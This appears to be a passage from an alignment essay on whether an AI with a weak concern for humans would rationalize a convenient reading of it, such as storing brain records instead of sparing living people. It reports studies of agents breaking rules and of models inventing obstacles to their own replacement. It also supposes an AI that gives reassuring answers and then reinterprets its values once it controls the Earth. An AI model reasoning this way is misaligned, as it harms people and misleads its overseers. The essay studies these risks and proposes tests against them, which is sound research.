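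Another experiment kept the cost of complying fixed and varied the wording of the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers for a company. Certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions said that a regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the models always complied. When the instructions said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19 to 100 percent.

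Vaguer wording let some models choose the cheaper supplier. But they may have thought that the vaguer rule didn't bind them, and perhaps would have thought so even if certified suppliers had been cheaper. We can't tell, because Okamoto and colleagues never changed which suppliers were cheaper. They also measured what the models bought, not how the models interpreted the rule. In 96 percent of violations, the model mentioned the regulation it was breaking, which often looks more like openly making a trade-off than reinterpreting the rule.

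*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varies which answer suits a model by giving it the same decision about replacing an AI system twice, once as the system that would be replaced and once as the replacement. Biased models invented difficulties with the change in the first role and dismissed the same difficulties in the second. The bias was greatest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2 percent. This suggests that a model's interests matter most when a case is close, although the models were recommending a decision, not interpreting a principle.

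### A direct test

A direct test would need to train both the main goal and the weak principle into a model. Suppose researchers train a model to run a simulated town. Nearly all of its reward comes from what the town's factories produce, and the rest comes from "keeping the library". In every training case, the library is a building that lends books. In the test, the library's roof collapses, and the town can either repair the building but stop lending, or close the building and lend the books from vans. Either choice could plausibly count as keeping the library, because the building and the lending always went together in training.

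In half of the test cases, the building would take a lot of money from the factories and the vans very little. In the other half, the researchers would swap these amounts and leave everything else the same. If $r$ is the reading on which keeping the library means lending books, the pull of the main goal is

$$P(r \mid r \text{ is cheap}) - P(r \mid r \text{ is expensive})$$

Drift alone would, on average, produce no difference between how often the model chose the vans when they were cheap and when they were expensive. Suppose it chose them 70 percent of the time when they were cheap and 40 percent when they were expensive. With 200 independent cases of each kind, the standard error of that 30-point difference would be about 5 points, so the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The cases would have to involve many different principles, because 200 versions of the same story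 are not really independent.

To rule out an ordinary trade-off, the researchers could let the town become so rich that neither option takes anything from the factories, and have the model choose again:

| Explanation | First choice | Choice once both are free |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | doesn't depend on the cost | doesn't depend on the earlier cost |
| Ordinary trade-off | follows the cost | returns to the reading it always preferred |
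| Motivated reinterpretation | follows the cost | keeps the reading that used to be cheap |

Another possible explanation for the last row is that a model might keep its first reading only because it has already acted on it. Mirtaheri and Belkin's results with planted answers suggest that this effect could be large. Researchers could test this with a comparison group, using a coin toss to decide which option to tell each model to carry out first. If these models kept their first reading just as often, a habit of consistency would explain why the others did too. The cost would still have influenced the other models' final reading, but only through their first choice.

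The researchers would also have to check that the model noticed both readings. In several cases from *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents acted on an ambiguous instruction without mentioning the ambiguity. A model that sees only one reading can't choose between two, so the researchers should first ask separate copies with nothing at stake what the principle could mean. The test should also include clear cases, such as whether burning every book counts as keeping the library. If cost has only a slight influence on interpretation, that influence should disappear in these cases.

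No such test could reproduce a weight of a trillionth, or even a millionth, because a reward that small would probably have no detectable effect on training. But the researchers could train models with weights of a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth, and see whether the bias grows as the principle gets weaker. They could also ask half of the models to explain what keeping the library means before telling them the cost of either option, and see whether this removes the bias, as earlier choices did for the dictators in Haisley and Weber's study.

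## Whether reflection would expose the rationalization

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that people naturally tend to quibble with the laws of duty. They question whether the laws are valid, or at least how strict they are, and try to make them fit their wishes. He thought ordinary people therefore need philosophy, because a clear account of where their principles come from would help them resist this tendency. The hope that an AI would protect its weak value rests on a similar idea. If the AI thought carefully about why it had come to equate caring about humans with storing records of their brains, it might notice how convenient the conclusion was and reject it.

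### Skill at arguing

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, are less confident than Kant that philosophy helps against rationalization. By rationalization they mean that something other than good evidence, such as self-interest, leads a person to favour a conclusion and then biases their search for reasons to believe it. In one example, a newspaper seller accidentally gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She decides that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that nearly everyone keeps extra change anyway. If she had seen somebody else receive the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it.

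Dana isn't lying, because she accepts, at least for the moment, that these reasons justify what she is doing. In a blog post with Schwitzgebel, Ellis (2018) compared rationalization to crime, which requires motive and opportunity, and argued that ethics and philosophy provide plenty of both. People care about the answers to moral questions but can rarely prove them, so they have to judge which premises are plausible, which objections are serious and when to stop looking for more.

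A slight bias in each of these judgments can add up. Suppose an AI starts out undecided between reading A, in which living people stay on a sunlit Earth, and reading C, in which it stores records of their brains. It then weighs 20 independent considerations that balance out, but its bias multiplies the odds of C by an extra factor of 1.1 each time. The odds end up at $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ to 1, so the AI is 87 percent sure of C. If it reviewed its judgments one at a time, it might not find any that looked unreasonable.

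The evidence that Schwitzgebel and Ellis review suggests that expertise gives little protection against rationalization. When Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave people moral dilemmas in different orders, the order influenced professional philosophers' judgments as much as anyone else's. The philosophers were also at least as likely to endorse general principles that fitted the judgments the order had produced. But another study found that ethicists' opinions matched their behaviour no more closely than other professors' did. This counts against the idea that expertise makes rationalization worse, because if ethicists were unusually good at inventing principles to excuse their own conduct, their opinions and behaviour should match more closely.

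Schwitzgebel and Ellis use Kant as a test case. Kant argued that the law need not protect a child born outside marriage from being killed, because the child was born outside the law. They suspect that prejudice led him to this conclusion and that he found the argument afterwards, though they admit this is speculation. If they are right, one of the most respected moral philosophers in history used a definition to exclude a human being from his concern despite reflecting on the question.

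Introspection may not expose the rationalization. People tend to think they are less biased than others, and someone who searches their own mind for bias and finds none may become more confident in a biased conclusion. An AI could do better by rerunning its reasoning under different conditions instead of introspecting. Reflection does sometimes lead people to conclusions that go against their strong interests. Some philosophers have accepted Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, though presumably few of them wanted it to be true.

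### When rationalizing is useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people rationalize because it often benefits them. An infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If it then makes up a belief that would have made pulling back sensible, it concludes that heights are dangerous. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. The belief did not cause the action, but it is true, and the child can use it in situations its instincts don't cover.

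Training could leave an AI with a habit of not harming people but no reason for the habit, and the AI might adopt a weak concern for them to explain its behaviour to itself. But the same process can follow any act. Cushman describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into believing they had chosen between holidays in Greece and Thailand, and people came to prefer the place they thought they had chosen. Similarly, an AI that had scanned everyone's brain for some other purpose might come to think that it cared about records.

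Cushman's argument depends on the original action coming from a source that is usually reliable, such as an instinct shaped by natural selection. Scanning everyone to clear the Earth might serve an AI's main projects very well without being evidence of what its concern for humans meant. In a reply to his critics, Cushman distinguishes the process he defends from ordinary motivated reasoning, so his defence doesn't extend to a reading that an agent adopts because it interferes little with its stronger goals. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate.

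The reply also discusses how a mind should resolve a conflict between its parts. Cushman compares such a mind to a company with headquarters in both New York and Los Angeles. Moving everyone to Topeka would unify the company, but closing the weaker office would be better. A mind that wants to be coherent therefore needs some way to decide which part to change. If an AI's concern for humans conflicts with its plans for the Earth, it can restore coherence by changing either. An AI that kept whichever contributed more to its overall success would keep its plans and change its concern for humans.

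### Rescuing a value

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on Arbital (a website about mathematics and AI alignment), Yudkowsky discusses what an agent should do when something it values turns out to be made of parts. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks its members should conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. More generally, he thinks that when X turns out to be made of Y, Y should by default inherit X's value.

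Yudkowsky presents this as a claim about what we ought to value, because physics can't establish it. The species can learn from physics what heat consists of, but not whether heat matters only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe. Someone who says there is "really" no heat has already taken a side on that question.

Yudkowsky then compares three agents. One is confused about warmth and knows it. Another has erased every feeling about warmth, and a third values the motion of particles as it once valued warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. The confused agent can't choose between them just by wanting to be consistent, because becoming either one would make it consistent. He argues for keeping the value by appealing to the confused agent's existing intuitions. To that agent, ceasing to care about anything doesn't seem like a sensible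 way to resolve confusion.

The choice is harder if the value could carry over to several things. Suppose the species had always valued the "heat" of fireplaces and of chili peppers as one thing. After learning that they are physically different, it could value both or change how it felt about one of them, and Yudkowsky's default doesn't determine which.

An AI with an ambiguous concern for humans is in a similar position. If it settles on A, it values living people and wants to keep valuing them, while if it settles on C, it values records, has plenty of them, and wants to keep valuing those. Neither AI will find a conflict among its values by examining them. The AI that settled on C might discover that it was wrong to believe its concern had always meant records. But it could correct this belief and still value records, just as someone can remain devout after learning that they took up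 their religion to please a spouse.

Yudkowsky describes a way to undo some mistakes. People who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might have decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learned that there was no such fluid, they could return to the feelings about warmth they had before the theory, and wouldn't need to find whatever most resembled caloric. Similarly, if an AI reached C through a false claim about how memory works, it could go back to the point before the mistake. This doesn't help if its argument for C contained no false claim about the world.

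He also suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it. An AI could ask what it would have come to care about if it had always known that bodies and memories can be separated. An advantage of this question is that it leaves out how much each interpretation would hinder the AI's stronger goals. But the answer depends on what else the AI imagines about its upbringing, including whether it grew up among living people or among records.

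People also have a protection that an AI may lack. Someone who has half persuaded themselves that warmth is meaningless still has the old feelings, so they can change their mind later. An AI that could edit its own values might remove the feelings that would have led it to reconsider.

### Holding one value to a stricter standard

In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, Dai (2012) warned against discarding values one at a time because they have no basis in fundamental physics, while keeping others that have no better basis. His example was *Timeless Identity*, in which Yudkowsky argued that after an atomically precise copy of a brain is made, there could be no fact about which of the two was the original. Dai read this as an argument that we should stop valuing physical continuity, a value that makes people reluctant to step into a machine that would destroy their body while scanning it. But pain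 and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either.

Yudkowsky replied that he still cared about continuity. After the idea that particles have individual identities turned out to be nonsense, he had tried to base continuity on cause and effect, or on the pattern that persists. Another reader defended him, arguing that pain might reduce to physics, whereas some claims about physical continuity might not correspond to anything. Dai answered that Yudkowsky had shown only that continuity can't depend on the identity of particles, and that he would also have needed to show that it can't mean anything else.

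Physical continuity is one of the main differences between reading A and reading B, in which people's minds run as simulations. An AI that wanted the Earth could argue that a body is only a changing collection of atoms, so caring about a particular one is a mistake. Reflection has a good chance of exposing this argument as a rationalization if the AI's main projects involve factories or works of art, because those are changing collections of atoms too. The AI would only have to apply the same standard to both, without agreeing with us about ethics. Reflection would be less useful if the AI's main projects concerned something that physics defines precisely, such as energy.

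Dai recommends keeping all our apparent values until we better understand how to carry them into a new picture of the world. If we discard one by mistake, we may live without it so long that we cannot recover it. An AI that followed this advice would keep caring about people's bodies while it considered B or C.

Dai had considered a less hopeful possibility in an earlier post. He imagined a robot whose goal was to collect spare change. When a prankster replaced its model of the world with one based on particle physics, the robot crashed because its goal referred to coins and the new model contained none. Dai suggested that humans might have a similar problem, because evolution put our concepts together haphazardly and there may be no principled way to translate them. In that case, an AI that examined its concern for humans would have no correct interpretation to discover.

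### Losing a value to simplicity

A weak value could also disappear even if it didn't interfere with the agent's stronger goals. *Value systematization*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes how an agent may come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians, for instance, begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and replace most of them with a concern for total welfare. Ngo thinks such changes trade off simplicity against *conservatism*, by which he means preserving one's existing values.

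The outcome can be good or bad for humans. An AI that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards agents in general. One that valued curiosity and access to tools might come to value power. The AI might then drop a value that didn't fit into the broader one, because that value would make up a larger share of the remaining complexity. Suppose an AI has ten values, each of which takes 100 words to describe, and nine of them merge into one that takes 150 words. The tenth goes from a tenth of the total description to two-fifths, so dropping it would simplify the AI's values considerably.

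If the AI is conservative about changing its values, that should count against dropping the weak one. But if it measures how much it is changing by the weight of the values affected, losing one with a weight of a millionth hardly counts as a change. The AI might drop the value even if sparing the Earth took no sunlight or computing power from its main projects, and all it gained was a simpler set of values.

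Simplicity also needn't favour the reading that takes the fewest resources to satisfy. "Minds that can want things" is a fairly simple category that includes living people, simulations and altered successors but excludes records that nobody runs. An AI that simplified its concern to this category would be less likely to choose reading C, though it might well choose reading D, the altered successors.

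Ngo gives reasons to think AIs will simplify their values less than people do. Human brains have tighter limits on size and data, so early AIs with human-level abilities may have less need to simplify. He also thinks a value is simple for an agent if the agent can state it using concepts it already needs for predicting the world. An AI that dealt with people would need detailed concepts of them anyway, so a concern for human flourishing might not add much complexity.

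But he warns that an AI may not organize its values until it meets a new situation. A politician may not think seriously about what they want to do with power until they have won the election. Similarly, an AI could give sincere and reassuring answers about its concern for humans, and only work out what that concern required once it controlled the Earth.

### What the agent has reason to correct

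An agent with a biased belief about what one of its values means can choose badly by its own standards. Suppose an AI gives its concern for humans a weight of a billionth, and would be 60 percent sure that this concern refers to A if it weighed the evidence without bias. Sparing the Earth's sunlight would take $4.5\times10^{-10}$ of the resources available to its main projects. The expected gain of $6\times10^{-10}$ is larger, so the AI should spare the Earth. But if the AI is only 30 percent sure of A because A is inconvenient, the expected gain seems to be only $3\times10^{-10}$, and it takes the sunlight.

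By the AI's own standards, this mistake loses it $1.5\times10^{-10}$, equivalent to a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it should be willing to use a great deal of computing power to avoid it. The same bias would make no difference at a weight of a millionth, where the AI would spare the Earth at either level of confidence, or at a trillionth, where it would take the sunlight at either level. So an AI that judges everything by one standard has the most reason to correct its bias when doing so would help people.

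A capable AI also has a general reason to avoid believing whatever suits it, because that habit would cause errors in practical work such as designing bridges. But a bias that affected only its beliefs about humans would do little harm to that work. Also, not every agent judges by a single standard. If an AI consists of competing drives and the strongest can block an inquiry, the drives toward getting the sunlight would be better served by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

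None of this applies if A and C were equally faithful to the value all along, because then choosing C is not a mistake. Reflection might only lead the AI to say openly that its concern for humans could have meant either and that it chose the one that required less, which would leave people no better off.

The AI would need another value to choose differently, such as a dislike of letting its other interests settle what its values mean. People sometimes feel this way about promises, and interpret an unclear promise generously because they made it. But an AI could be perfectly rational and accurate without this value, so its designers would have to instil it.

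### Reversing the costs

An agent that suspects itself of rationalizing can ask whether it would have reached the same conclusion if the other one had been more convenient. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest a similar test, asking whether you would still find your reasons sufficient if you had no preference about the conclusion. They also suggest asking whether you would have kept your belief if those reasons had not been available. Dana fails both tests, because she would have found her excuses feeble if the $20 had not been involved, and would have looked for others if she had not had those.

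An experiment on college admissions shows how comparing cases can reveal a rationalization that would look reasonable in any single case. Participants who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rate a Black applicant lower. When the applicant had excellent school results and mediocre entrance-test scores, they said test scores mattered more. When the applicant had the opposite record, they said school results mattered more.

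An AI could run this test on copies of itself by telling half of them that sparing the Earth would take almost no resources and storing records would take a lot. It would need real copies, because an agent that only imagined the reversal could easily convince itself that it would have been fair. It would also have to swap the benefits of each reading, because it may favour altered successors that take many resources but are useful to its main projects.

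The test would miss a value the AI had lost to simplicity, because the copies would have lost it too. It would also miss a bias in an earlier conclusion. In another example from Schwitzgebel and Ellis, Dana later sees Julio keep extra change at a café. She has nothing to gain from his choice, and she honestly reasons that if it was fine for her, it is fine for him. Reversing the payoffs in Julio's case wouldn't expose the mistake. To catch this kind of bias, the AI would have to start its copies from a point before it first considered what its concern meant.

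If the copies disagree, the AI learns that its stronger goals affected its reading, but not which reading is right. An AI that wants accurate beliefs would then look at the evidence again. One that thinks its value never had a settled meaning would expect the copies to disagree and see no reason to change its choice. The test would take few resources, so an AI that judges by one standard has reason to run it whenever the result could change what it does. An AI that was already avoiding inconvenient evidence might not run it, like the dictator-game players who wouldn't click a free button to learn what the other person would get.

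### Fixing the rule in advance

An AI could instead decide how to translate its values before it knew how much any translation would interfere with its other goals. This resembles the early choices that seemed to keep some dictators honest in Haisley and Weber's experiment. Deciding early prevents the AI from adjusting the rule to suit its plans, or from continuing to search for a better translation only when it dislikes the one it has.

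But an AI could guess very early how much some interpretations would interfere with its plans. A stored record takes up less room than a living person, whatever those plans turn out to be. To keep such guesses from influencing the rule at all, the AI would have to adopt it before having any main projects, or its designers would have to choose it. The rule's own words might also become ambiguous later, so an AI that adopted the rule "preserve what matters about people" would achieve very little.

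An early rule could also be wrong. Yudkowsky discusses what a superintelligence should do with a person's existing moral theories when it works out what that person would want if they knew more. It could keep these theories unless doing so required an enormous stretch, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or start again from the person's basic feelings. He thinks we can't yet calculate where each rule would lead, and he considers letting one person look at the results before choosing. Unlike fixing the rule in advance, this would catch a rule with horrifying results, but it would also let that person's wishes affect the choice. He points out that ancient Greeks might have rejected a good future because glorious death in battle mattered so little in it.

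A narrower rule avoids some of this difficulty. The AI could commit only to Dai's advice, and do nothing irreversible to people while it was unsure what its concern for them meant. It could then learn more without first choosing among readings. However, it would have to leave people alive for as long as the uncertainty lasted, which would set back its main projects if they needed the Earth soon.

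Before an AI knows which reading of a weak value would interfere with its main projects, those projects give it little reason to object to a fair rule for choosing between readings. Once it knows, they may give it a reason to abandon the rule. If the AI valued following the rule for its own sake, goal-content integrity, the tendency to preserve one's final goals, would lead it to keep the rule. But if the rule was only a method for finding out what the weak value meant, and that question turned out to have no answer, the AI could drop the rule without going against any of its values.

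### A judge with no stake

The AI could also leave the decision to a part of itself, or a separate copy, that had nothing to gain from the Earth. This judge would search for evidence itself, so it could notice an argument the rest of the AI had been avoiding. Copies of Anthropic's models judged evidence from the cybersecurity incidents much more evenly than the originals had while trying to finish their tasks.

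The judge might still share the AI's other biases. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think rationalization does the most harm in a community whose members start from similar views, and they recommend arguing with people who see things differently. A thousand copies of one AI would have the same training and concepts, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. The main projects could also influence the result if the rest of the AI chose what evidence the judge saw or how to word the question.

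It is also hard to design a judge that is impartial but still cares about the answer. A judge that cared about nothing would have no reason to examine the question carefully. One that cared only about humans might favour whichever reading gave humans the most resources, even if they would gain little from it. The people concerned know a good deal about what they want, but they also have the largest stake in the answer.

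An AI that gave the weak value a weight of a millionth would risk fairly little by accepting the judge's decision, since it could easily spare the resources A requires. With a weight of a trillionth, it could accept the judge's interpretation and still refuse to give up those resources. But if the AI thought A and C were equally faithful, it would have no reason to appoint a judge unless it valued impartiality for its own sake.
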